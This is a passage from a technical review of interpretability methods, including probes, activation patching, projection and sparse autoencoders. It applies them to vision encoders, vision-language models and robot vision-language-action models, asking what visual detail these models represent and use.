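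In the detailed network, differences in tilt are larger than differences in colour, so scarlet pairs with sky blue and brick red with navy. None of these neighbours matches those in the label-only network, so the alignment is 0, while random pairing would average 1/3. A probe can still decode the colour perfectly from both networks.

Two networks that represent the same content with the same geometry may still use different codes. Suppose a second network has the same states as the detailed network but with every sign reversed, so that scarlet is (−0.9, −1). All distances and angles are unchanged, and the alignment is 1. But the probe trained on the detailed network scores scarlet at −1.26, outputs "blue", and gets the other three blocks wrong too. A high similarity score between seen and hidden trials would therefore not show that the hidden block's state is in the format used for seeing,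 but cross-decoding can test this directly.

Much of the match between two models' representations can come from categories. Wang and colleagues compared language models trained only on text with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and found that prompting a language model to "see" what a caption described increased the alignment. One of the largest gains was for the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a dish of fried rice in an omelette. The caption's neighbours included a lizard and a cultural centre without the prompt, but were other foods with it, as in the vision model. Grouping foods together requires knowing what kind of thing each one is, but it is little evidence that a model represents where the omelette lies on the plate. The researchers also averaged states over all layers and generated words, so their measure could not have detected a spatial layout.

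### Changing a state to see what follows

A property can be readable from a network's activations even if the network never uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the network on a red block and on a blue one, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes from "blue" to "red". The robot study that copied activations from one scene into another used this method under the name activation injection. A changed answer shows that the copied activations were enough to cause the change in that setting, but not which part of them mattered.

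Patching can also create a state that the network never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. For example, the states for red blocks might all lie within a circle of radius 1, with one state 1 to the right of the centre and another 1 above it. Copying the first state's horizontal coordinate into the second gives a point 1 to the right and 1 above, which is √2 (about 1.41) from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

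Grant and colleagues also found states outside the normal range when they applied three common methods to real language models. Such a state may be harmless. If a later layer multiplies its input by weights W, and the abnormal part v satisfies Wv = 0, then v does not change the layer's output. In other cases, the abnormal part can activate a pathway that normally plays no role and happens to produce the answer the researcher expected. The experiment then appears to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use. It is therefore worth checking whether a patched state resembles natural ones, although the kind of resemblance that matters depends on the claim.

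The opposite kind of intervention removes information. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

z′ = z − (z · ŵ) ŵ.

Researchers often conclude that a network needs a property if its performance falls after they project out the probe's direction, and that it doesn't if performance stays the same. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. Suppose the state contains the colour twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe reads the colour from the second copy. In small networks that tracked brackets and binary sequences, new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked.

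Jiang recommends repeating the projection, with a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this procedure reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of these representations had looked irrelevant in the single-direction test. The method covers only information that a linear probe can read, but retraining the probe takes little compute, and anyone who claims to have removed a label should do it. In the covered-block case, a researcher who projects out "red" should train a new colour probe before interpreting whatever remains.

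A finer tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Researchers can then look for a feature that responds to, say, red objects and turn it up or down. This method has the same problem with abnormal states. Grant and colleagues found that the rewritten activations differ from natural ones even before anyone edits a feature, and they mention experiments that multiplied features by as much as 15. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features even in networks with random weights. It also notes that removing a feature the network uses may have no visible effect, because networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same output.

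### Information that a model has but does not use

The diagram study combined probing with intervention and retraining. Yoshida and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-VL 8B, an open vision-language model, and asked it about eleven properties of each diagram. The model named the colour of shape A correctly in 95.5% of cases, but gave the correct direction of the arrow between A and B in 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes could still read the arrow's direction above chance from the language model's states, especially at the words that specified A and B.

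To find out which readable information the model used, the researchers took every image position where a probe beat chance and replaced its state with an average state. They compared the effect with that of replacing the same number of random positions. For the shape of A, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy by 55.7 percentage points more than the random one in a late layer of the encoder. Near the end of the language model, the targeted replacement made no difference, although probes could still read the shape from the image positions there, presumably because the model had already passed on the information it used. For arrow direction, the test was uninformative because accuracy was already close to chance and could hardly fall.

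Retraining only the language model on 4,900 examples, with the visual encoder frozen, raised accuracy on arrow direction from 53.9% to 70.8%, and accuracy on the other ten properties also improved. Since the encoder had not changed, its output must already have contained enough information for the better answers. A robot that cannot report the tilt of a hidden block might likewise encode the tilt somewhere in its internal states.

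It is less clear what information the model had before retraining. Probes worked about as well after retraining as before, and Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the language model mainly learned to use signals that were already there, though they accept that linear probes may have missed a change. Probes on the encoder stayed close to chance for arrow direction in these diagrams, so the language model may instead have learned to work out direction from smaller details, such as the arrowhead's position. The evidence that direction was readable at all is also weaker than the evidence for colour or shape, because the researchers counted any accuracy above chance as a success and examined many layers and positions.

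The encoder limited performance on at least one property. On the task of judging whether a path of two arrows led from A to B, training the language model alone raised accuracy only from 55.9% to 59.1%, while training the encoder with it raised it to 68.0%.

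## What the visual encoder represents

The first question about the covered block was whether a VLA has a sensory-level state. The visual encoder is the obvious place to look for one, because in most designs it takes only pixels as input. Whether its patch features keep the block's position, tilt and shade depends on how the encoder processes an image and what its training rewarded.

### From pixels to a grid of vectors

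The encoders in these robots are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the design, which treats squares of an image much as a language model treats words. If the image is H pixels high and W pixels wide, and each square has sides of P pixels, the number of patches is

N = HW / P².

OpenVLA, an open robot model from 2024, is a convenient example. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) gives its dimensions. OpenVLA uses the same image and patch sizes as PaliGemma 2, so a 224 × 224 pixel image is divided into 14 × 14 pixel patches, making 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

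A trained linear layer then turns the 588 numbers into a vector. In OpenVLA's SigLIP encoder this vector has 1,152 numbers, about twice as many as the patch, so this step could preserve every pixel value exactly. The encoder also adds a position embedding, a trained vector that depends only on the patch's place in the grid. Without it, the network would have no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these embeddings contain nothing about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the network has to learn from data that, for example, patch 17 lies directly below patch 1.

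The grid then passes through a stack of layers, 27 of them in the larger SigLIP encoders. Each layer makes two additions to the vectors:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z)),

z(next) = z′ + MLP(norm(z′)).

Here "norm" rescales each vector, attention mixes information between patches, and the MLP is a small network that processes each patch separately. Attention has no distance limit, so even after the first layer, the vector for a patch on the block's edge can include information from the opposite corner of the image. The output still has one vector for each of the 256 patches.

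OpenVLA runs every image through two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, and joins their outputs patch by patch. SigLIP contributes 1,152 numbers per patch and DINOv2 contributes 1,024, for a total of 2,176. A small network then converts these to the backbone's width of 4,096. Before that conversion, the 256 patches hold 256 × 2,176 = 557,056 numbers, while the image has only 150,528, so the size of the output does not force the encoders to reduce an image to the names of the objects in it.

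The grid is coarse, though. If the camera's view of the table is 80 centimetres wide, each patch covers 5 centimetres, and grasping a block usually requires knowing its position more precisely than that. Any finer information about position, and all information about tilt, has to be in the values of the vectors.

### What training rewards

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, trained SigLIP to judge whether an image and a caption belong together. The image encoder produces one vector x for the whole image and a text network produces one vector y for the caption, both scaled to length 1. The score for the pair is

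s = t (x · y) + b,

where t and b are numbers that training adjusts. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

log(1 + e^(−zs)),

with z = 1 for a matching pair and z = −1 for any other pair. Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10. If the two vectors are at right angles, s is −10, and the loss is about 10 for a matching pair but only 0.00005 for a mismatched one. If the vectors coincide, s is 0 and the loss is 0.69 in both cases. Training therefore pulls matching vectors together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Zhai and colleagues found that groups of about 32,000 pairs were large enough, which means comparing each image with its own caption and with almost 32,000 wrong ones.

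The image vector needs a good deal of information about objects, colours and settings to tell so many captions apart. But it only needs what captions mention, and in Zhai and colleagues' English-language training the text network received at most 16 tokens per caption. "Red wooden block on a table" fits the block equally well at 10 degrees and at 40, and the loss doesn't reward the encoder for preserving the difference or for erasing it. The score also depends on a single vector for the image, whereas a robot uses the grid of patch features. The loss doesn't evaluate patch features individually, so any information a patch feature carries about its own small square is a by-product of training.

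DINO-type encoders are trained without text. Training makes several views of one photograph by randomly cropping it and altering its colours, and rewards the network for producing matching outputs for the different views. The target outputs come from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the first copy's. DINOv2 also hides some patches from the first copy, which must predict the second copy's outputs at those places, so individual patch features get their own training signal.

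Training DINOv2 for agreement across views favours features that survive cropping and recolouring, such as an object's shape and the arrangement of its parts. It discourages a precise record of shade, which changes from view to view. Based on the objectives alone, SigLIP would probably keep the covered block's colour better than its tilt, and DINOv2 would probably keep shape and layout better than shade. This is only a prediction, but it agrees with the reason *OpenVLA* (2024) gives for combining the two encoders, which is that adding DINOv2 features had improved spatial reasoning in earlier work.

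Neither encoder is literally a classifier. A classifier has a fixed list of categories and outputs a score for each, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues' original networks did after training on collections with up to 21,000 categories. SigLIP has no such list. A user can make it classify afterwards by writing the category names as captions. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives the usual formula for the probability of category k,

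P(k) = e^(s_k) / Σ e^(s_l),

where s_k is the image's score with the name of category k, and the sum runs over all the names. The user chooses the names and can change them without retraining anything. A robot skips this step altogether, and its backbone receives the grid of vectors instead of a name.

This answers only the simplest version of the worry. An encoder that never outputs a category could still have lost everything a caption leaves out, and the training objective is not enough to determine whether it has.

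### Detail and category, layer by layer

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of information in SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. They froze the encoder and took its features from one layer at a time. They then used a linear probe to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and a decoder to reconstruct the original images.

| SigLIP 2 layer | Category accuracy | Reconstruction quality | Typical pixel error |
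|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (earliest) | 12.8% | 29.6 dB | 3.3% of the brightness range |
| 26 (deepest) | 86.3% | 20.9 dB | 9.0% of the brightness range |

The reconstruction score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10 × log₁₀(1 / E), where E is the average squared error. The last column follows from this formula. For example, 20.9 dB means E = 0.0081, whose square root is 0.09. The average squared error is about seven times larger at the deepest layer than at the earliest one.

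Tong and colleagues conclude that deeper layers progressively discard fine spatial information in favour of abstract features. The direction of the change is clear, but how large it appears depends partly on the decoder. They trained their decoder on 3 million images and note that more data, chosen to suit the images of interest, can reduce the loss of quality. Some of the detail missing from the reconstructions may therefore still be in the features.

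Even the lower figure, 20.9 dB, reflects a lot of detail. Suppose the pixels in a picture typically differ from their average by a quarter of the brightness range. A decoder given only the average would draw a uniform rectangle and score 12 dB. At 20.9 dB, the typical error is little more than a third as large. A decoder given only the word "block", or even a full list of the objects on the table, could not achieve this, because it would have no information about where the objects are.

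Category accuracy rises with depth because a linear probe can extract the category more easily from deeper layers. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so a deep layer cannot contain information about the image that the first layer lacked. The encoder reorganises visual information as well as losing some of it, and the last layer may retain information other than the category even when its category score is high.

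Pixel error could be low even if a decoder drew the covered block at the wrong angle, because the block is small and most of a robot's camera image is table and background. A probe for tilt, trained on blocks that share a description, would test the last layer more directly.

Most vision-language models take their features from late layers, which retain the least detail. *Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the other layers in two video models that normally use the second-to-last encoder layer, using seven sets of questions. Another layer did better in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and question set, but never by more than 3.4 percentage points. In the model with a SigLIP encoder, the last layer was best on five of the seven sets, including one about depth and distance. An earlier layer, the 23rd of 27, was best for estimating where a person was looking.

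This suggests that late layers keep enough spatial information to answer questions about which object is closer. It is weak evidence against using early layers, however, because Liu and colleagues did not retrain the models. The network that passes visual features to the language model was trained on features from the second-to-last layer, which puts features from distant layers at a disadvantage whatever they contain.

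### What robot training does to the encoder

Grasping needs visual details that captions omit, so a robot should perform worse if its encoder never adapts to control. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training each vision-language model in their study on robot data twice, once with all its weights free to change and once with the encoder frozen. In a simulator called Calvin, the score is the average number of tasks completed in a sequence of five. In SimplerEnv, it is the percentage of successful attempts at four tasks, such as picking up a carrot.

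| Model | Calvin, encoder trained | Calvin, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, encoder trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

PaliGemma, the source of π0.5's encoder, lost the most. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the losses. With its encoder frozen, the 7B model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, twice as many as the whole 3B model, yet it did much worse than the fully trained 3B model. Freezing the vectors that represent words, instead of the encoder, had little effect and slightly improved the 7B model's score on SimplerEnv.

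The switch from photographs to computer-generated scenes cannot be the main reason the encoders struggled, because an encoder improved without training on any simulated images. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict robot actions from real camera images before turning it into a robot model, then froze the encoder for the robot training itself. The model succeeded in 27.6% of SimplerEnv attempts without the extra stage, 28.0% when that stage changed only the language model, and 45.7% when it changed the encoder too. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between features that suit answering questions and features that suit fine control.

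What the encoder gained is less certain. It may have started to preserve details it used to lose, such as the exact edge of a carrot, or it may have put details it already had into a form the rest of the network could use more easily. Success rates cannot distinguish these possibilities, but reconstructing images from the encoder before and after robot training, or probing it for tilt, would help.

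Robot training can also damage visual features. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations and trained linear probes to identify 100 ImageNet categories from its intermediate visual layers. Probe accuracy fell from 79.9% before fine-tuning to 77.5% after. They also tested OpenVLA and Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from, on signs and symbols. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board showing a named symbol, while Prismatic had to state where that board was. Prismatic scored 62% on public-information signs and 47% on arrows, while OpenVLA scored 24% and 26%. Both scored 69% on colours, perhaps because colour is useful in robot tasks and so remains in the training data. The comparison is imperfect because Prismatic answered in words and OpenVLA answered by moving an arm.

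Kachaev and colleagues repaired some of the damage by adding a second goal to the fine-tuning:

total loss = action loss − 0.2 × (1/k) Σ cos(u_j, z_j).

Here k is the number of patches, z_j is the feature that a separate, frozen image encoder assigns to patch j, and u_j is OpenVLA's backbone state for that patch, converted to the same length as z_j. The cosine is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The model therefore learned to act while keeping its visual states close, patch by patch, to those of a good general-purpose encoder. Probe accuracy rose to 82.1%, higher than before fine-tuning. The success rate of π0.5 also improved by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on four sets of simulated tasks.

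The repair worked better when applied to the middle layers of the backbone than to OpenVLA's encoder. Kachaev and colleagues infer that most of the damage occurs after the encoder, where visual and verbal information mix. That is plausible, but a correction may work best somewhere other than where the fault arose. Their probe also tested only for category information. A fine-tuned network could get worse at distinguishing a cup from a bottle but better at representing the cup's orientation, and the probe would detect only the decline.

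Kachaev and colleagues' results with a frozen encoder complicate the comparison with Zhang and colleagues. Across all 13 test conditions, OpenVLA succeeded in 1% to 5% of attempts when its encoder was frozen during fine-tuning, compared with 23% to 81% when it was not. OpenVLA had already been trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, so a lack of experience with robots can hardly explain the drop. They suggest that the frozen encoder's features stopped matching the parts of the network that were still being trained. If so, a robot's failure with a frozen encoder is not by itself good evidence that the encoder lacks visual detail.

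### Sensory-level, but unlike early visual cortex

The encoder's output is a sensory-level representation in a limited sense. Each vector belongs to a place in the image, and the full grid preserves enough of the scene's appearance for a decoder to redraw it approximately, which would be impossible from a label-level state. However, the reconstruction evidence comes from SigLIP 2 and ordinary images, and none of these studies measured how precisely a robot's encoder represents the tilt or shade of a small object. Before testing with the covered block, a researcher would have to show that the patch features distinguish a tilt of 10 degrees from one of 40 while the block is in full view.

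The change from detail to category resembles the one from early visual cortex to the higher ventral areas. But early visual cortex is always active, and Dijkstra proposes that imagining an object partly consists of suppressing activity that doesn't fit it. The encoder has no ongoing activity to suppress, because it computes one grid for each image and then stops. If the camera is covered, it processes the black frame like any other image.

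Early visual cortex also receives signals from higher areas, but in a standard encoder information travels only from the first layer to the last, and the backbone and action layers send nothing back to it. When the cup is down, identical pixels therefore produce identical patch features, whether the cup hides a red block or a blue one. Some designs give the encoder an input besides the image. In a variant from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), for example, the instruction adjusts the features of both encoders.

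Global attention complicates any test because a patch feature can contain information from anywhere in the image after a single layer. A neuron in V1, by contrast, responds to a small part of the view, so its location indicates which part of the scene it represents. The block's tilt may be readable from patches that show only bare table, so a researcher who records or replaces only the patches showing the block could miss that information.

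## What happens to visual information in the backbone and the action layers

The encoder turns the image of the red block into a few patch features whose values depend on the block's colour, position and outline. The backbone, whose layers were first trained to predict words, then changes these features at every layer, and details such as the block's tilt may fade. The action layers may turn what remains into a movement, which can depend on where the block was without representing the block.

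### Image tokens in models that answer questions

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, followed image tokens through three vision-language models that answer questions rather than control robots. Their main example is LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which has a SigLIP encoder. The other two models gave consistent results.

They looked at one ingredient of attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. Comparing queries with keys gives the attention weights, and the values are the contents that the layer mixes:

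output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. A word that attends to part of the picture therefore receives the value at that image position. In these models, the image comes before the text, and the attention mask stops earlier positions from attending to later ones. Unlike in π0.5, the question therefore cannot affect the image values.

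Liu and colleagues tested the values on six tasks, four on outlining objects and two on matching them. For comparison, they ran the same tasks on the features the language model receives from its encoder and on the original SigLIP, before any training alongside a language model. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Features entering the language model | Best image value inside it | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
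| Separate an object from its background after five examples | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outline the kind of object that several photographs share | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outline the region that fits a category name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outline the object that a phrase describes | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Match the same part of an object in two photographs | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Follow an object's outline through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

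The language model improved on its input in all six tasks, but the original SigLIP still did better in three of them. Training the encoder together with the language model had made the encoder's features worse at every task, and the language model only partly made up for this. The middle column also has an advantage because it gives the best result from any layer and any attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer), while each encoder supplied one set of features. That could explain some of the two- or three-point gains in outlining, but it is less likely to explain the nine-point gain in matching parts.

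Performance rose and then fell with depth. On the outlining tasks, it improved gradually up to layers 14 and 15, then dropped steeply. On the matching tasks, it changed little at first, improved in layers 7 to 10, and then declined steadily. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later layers mainly produce the text of the answer.

All six tasks require information about where something is, so the image positions in the middle layers of a language model contain more than a list of what is in the picture. But a category stored at each patch would be enough for some of the outlining. Following one particular object through a video requires more than that, but none of the tasks measures tilt or shade.

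Some of the keys at image positions were nearly identical for every picture. If a researcher recorded these keys with the block in view and found them again after the cup covered it, the match would not show that the model still represented the block, because nearly the same keys would appear for an unrelated picture.

### Depth before and after action training

A robot's backbone is trained further on movements, which could preserve spatial detail because grasping needs it. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou, 2026) tested this by comparing a robot model, MolmoAct2-LIBERO, with Molmo2-ER, the vision-language model it was built from. Both have the same 36 backbone layers, so any difference between them comes from action training.

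The property they chose was depth, the distance from the camera to each visible point. They trained a new probe on the image tokens of every layer of both models to draw a depth map of the scene, using 400 frames from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The correct answers came from Depth-Anything-3, a network that estimates depth from single images. A pixel counted as correct if

max(d̂ / d, d / d̂) < 1.25,

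where d̂ is the probe's estimate and d is the reference. Before scoring, they rescaled and shifted each depth map to fit the reference, so the score reflects the shape of the scene and not absolute distances.

| Backbone layer | Correct pixels, before action training | Correct pixels, after action training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 63.6% |
| 8 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| 20 | 68.4% | 64.4% |
| 28 | 71.2% | 62.9% |
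| 35 (last) | 75.2% | 50.6% |

The robot model scored lower than Molmo2-ER at every layer. The larger change came in the last seven layers, where Molmo2-ER gained 4 percentage points and the robot model lost 12.3.

To find the cause, Hackett and colleagues deleted the outputs of one type of component in three layers at a time and trained a new probe on the last layer. Deleting the MLP outputs in the robot model's last three layers raised its final score from 50.6% to 58.4%, recovering nearly two thirds of the loss. Deleting the attention outputs in the same layers added only 3.1 points, and deleting the late MLP outputs in Molmo2-ER added 1.5. The robot model had already scored 57.6% at layer 32, just before the layers with deleted outputs, so the deletion seems to have prevented further damage without uncovering depth information that layer 32 lacked.

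Small differences in this experiment mean little, because each score comes from a single training run and neighbouring layers sometimes differ by about 6 points for no obvious reason. The gap of almost 25 points at the last layer is much too large to dismiss. It is harder to say how much detail a score of 50% or 70% represents. The probe had 41.8 million parameters, and runs of the same task could appear in both its training and its test data, so it may have matched a familiar scene to its usual depth map. That would inflate both models' scores, but it would not easily explain why one model's score rises where the other's falls.

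Probe accuracy also depended on where in a layer the probe was applied. In Molmo2-ER, probes on the sum of all MLP outputs up to a given layer got 80% to 84% of pixels right for most of the network, while probes on the full state got 66% to 75%. Hackett and colleagues think that large values carried over from the input mask the depth signal in the full state. If a probe for the covered block's tilt fails on the full state, researchers should therefore try the MLP outputs separately.

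The late rise in visual information in Molmo2-ER seems to conflict with the late fall in LLaVA-OneVision, but the two studies used different models and tasks and very different probes, and one examined values while the other examined whole states. The fall in LLaVA-OneVision shows that a late loss is not unique to robot models, though action training did turn Molmo2-ER's late gain into a loss.

### Which layers the action expert depends on

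Depth information could disappear from the last backbone layer without affecting the robot's movements, because the action experts of MolmoAct2 and π0.5 can also use what the middle layers contain. MolmoAct2's action expert receives keys and values from every backbone layer, and π0.5's attends to the image tokens layer by layer.

An experiment on π0.5 is consistent with this. Grant and colleagues replaced the states in one backbone layer with a reconstruction that gave every position the same average vector, then tested the robot on simulated tasks. The robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts without the replacement, in none when the replacement was in any of layers 0 to 12, and in 5% when it was in layer 13. When the replacement was in one of the last four layers (14 to 17), the robot still succeeded in 60% to 85% of attempts.

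By the last few layers, then, differences between image positions hardly affect the action. They may have had their effect earlier, because averaging in layer 15 doesn't change what the expert received from layers 0 to 14. Either way, the early and middle layers of the backbone are the better place to look for the covered block's tilt, because the layout of the states there affects what the robot does.

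Grant and colleagues also matched the weights of MLP neurons in π0.5's backbone with words. The share of neurons associated with motion verbs such as "pick" and "push" rose from 25.8% in the first layer to 40.3% in the last, while the share associated with objects fell from 22.3% to 17.7%. This trend is consistent with the preceding evidence, although weights only indicate what a neuron can contribute, not what it does for a particular image.

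### Replaying a movement in the wrong scene

In the experiment where π0.5 carried out a recorded task in a different scene, Grant and colleagues first recorded the action expert's activations during a successful run of task A. Then, while the robot attempted task B, they replaced the outputs of the expert's last two layers, 16 and 17, with the recorded ones in all 50 action slots at every time step. They didn't change the image and instruction tokens, so the model still had access to the current images and the instruction for task B.

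To score the result, they measured whether the robot's actions pointed in the same direction as those of task A or those of task B:

Δ = cos(injected run, A) − cos(injected run, B).

A positive Δ means the robot followed task A, which the paper calls an override. The main rates exclude near-ties, where Δ is within 0.05 of zero. The test covered five VLAs.

| Model | Override rate | Override rate with near-ties | Success at task B |
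|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% (hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures with near-ties compare the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the numbers in its action commands. GR00T N1.5's drop from 57.0% to 6.7% means that the hand barely followed the movement for task A, regardless of what the commands resembled.

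The 52.1% for SmolVLA is an average across two interventions. Injecting activations into its action expert produced overrides in 78.6% of runs, and injecting them into its backbone did so in 25.6%. The robot tended to reach for the wrong place after expert injections and to stall after backbone injections. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its expert alternates between attending to the backbone and attending to its own action slots. That may be right, but the weaker effect may partly reflect a weaker intervention, since they could overwrite only the MLP's contribution to each layer in SmolVLA, while they overwrote the whole state in π0.5.

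The rate for π0.5 is less surprising than it looks. Layer 17 is the last layer of the expert, and the model computes its corrections to the movement from that layer's output. Once someone has replaced this output, the current images have almost no way to influence the action. Grant and colleagues work this out themselves when they discuss the random noise from which each movement starts:

final action = action in A + (noise in B − noise in A).

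If both runs start from the same noise, the model reproduces the recorded action exactly. The override therefore results largely from the location of the intervention, and it does not show that π0.5 ignores the scene without an intervention.

As a control, they injected random vectors of the same size. The robot's actions then resembled task A in 45.5% of 200 runs, about what chance would give, so the effect depends on the content of the recorded state. The recorded states were abnormal in their new setting. At layer 16, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covers 95% of natural states. But the random vectors were at least as abnormal and did not produce task A, so abnormality alone cannot explain the effect. An equal mixture of recorded and current states still produced task A in 34 of 35 runs, while a mixture with one quarter from the recording did so in only 4.

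Whether the robot replays a timed sequence is less certain. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps, the actions still resembled task A in 70% to 87% of runs, depending on the version of π0.5. A constant bias towards one side of the table could explain much of that result. The shape of the hand's path is better evidence. It was closer to task A's path than to task B's in 90.7% of 270 runs on one set of tasks.

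They repeated the test on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after training π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, including putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the stacking activations while the instruction was about the toy, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they injected the toy activations while the instruction was to stack the blocks, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials and reached for the toy but failed to grasp it in the other 8. The arm never performed the wrong task without injection, and did so once in 48 trials with random vectors.

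This was also the arm that reached for the recorded position after the object had moved. When the same network received the ordinary instruction and no injected state, it reached for the object in its new place.

So π0.5 did use the current image to find the object, and the injected state came from a stage at which the network had already turned an earlier image into a destination. In effect, such a state specifies a point relative to the robot's base, for example 40 centimetres ahead and 10 to the left, and a movement to make there. (The coordinates could also be relative to the scene as a whole. Grant and colleagues note that they did not test this by shifting everything in the simulation together.)

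A researcher could easily mistake such a state for a visual one. Suppose an activation in the action layers takes one value when the red block is on the left and another when it is on the right. A probe reads the block's position from it without error, and the same value returns after the cup covers the block. The state passes a test for content, but it may specify only which way the hand should go. If so, the robot would still grasp the block if someone secretly swapped the red one for a blue one. To count as perception-like, a state would have to carry properties of the block that the planned movement does not need, such as its shade.

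### What the instruction contributes

The scene alone did not fully determine the movement, since removing the instruction lowered success. The size of the drop depended on whether the image showed which task to do. In one LIBERO set, ten different tasks share a single scene, and π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% when Grant and colleagues gave it an empty instruction. In another set, the objects vary from task to task, and its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in that second set fell only from 100% to 96%, while SmolVLA failed every time without the instruction.

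The instruction seems to select one of the trained tasks, and the model then uses the images to carry it out. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 attempts. Replacing the object's name with another in the same scene had no statistically significant effect on where the hand ended up.

Grant and colleagues located this selection by replacing the instruction with meaningless filler and editing the backbone. Adding a single direction to the states at the instruction positions in layer 2 restored the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 for the true instruction, 12 for the filler alone, and 6 for a random direction of the same size. Because the edit changed only text positions, the result gives little evidence about whether words alter the image tokens.

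Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, made finer changes to the wording. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing the direction ("right" for "left"), naming an object that was not in the scene, and removing the text. Then they restored the original activations in the action expert, one layer at a time, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

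Reversing a direction had some of the largest effects in both π0.5 and a newer GR00T model, N1.7. Naming an absent object had little effect, which agrees with the finding about object names. In π0.5, the activations as a whole changed visibly only when the researchers reversed a direction or deleted the text.

For π0.5, the layer-by-layer results depend on the method. Restoring activations one layer at a time is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used a cheaper estimate,

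effect ≈ (a_clean − a_changed) · ∇M,

where the two a's are the activations with the original and the altered instruction, and ∇M is the rate at which the error changes with the activation. In GR00T N1.7 the estimate agreed closely with the real intervention (r = 0.946). In π0.5 the two were practically unrelated (r = 0.089), and for reversed directions they even had opposite signs. Claims about which layers of π0.5 process language should therefore rest on the direct test, which Wulff and Cangelosi ran only on selected layers.

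The study also compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly went right when told "right" would have been counted as making an error. The results show that direction words affect the movement, but not that the robot understands them.

### Probes for the task, the scene and progress

Probes on VLAs are most accurate for properties that amount to labels. Grant and colleagues identified the current task from OpenVLA-OFT's activations with 97.7% to 100% accuracy from layer 8 onwards, and from GR00T N1.5's with 100% accuracy. A probe on π0.5's backbone identified the type of instruction the model had received, such as correct or empty, with 99.3% accuracy. Such accuracy is unsurprising, since the instruction is part of the input and many tasks have their own scene.

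Results for the physical state of the scene are weaker. A probe on π0.5's action expert explained 45% of the variation in the state recorded by the simulator. In SmolVLA, probes on the expert recovered 58% of what a probe with access to the true state could predict, compared with 13% for probes on the backbone. This suggests the action layers contain more information about the current state than the backbone does. However, the state includes the position of the robot's arm, and π0.5 receives the arm's joint positions as input, so a probe can score well without any visual information about objects.

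Grant and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Molinari and colleagues, *Emergent world representations in OpenVLA*, as evidence that probes can find the structure of a world model in OpenVLA, meaning an internal record of the scene and of how actions change it. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite other work that read object states and the position of the robot's hand from VLA backbones, though an object state such as "drawer open" could be only a label.

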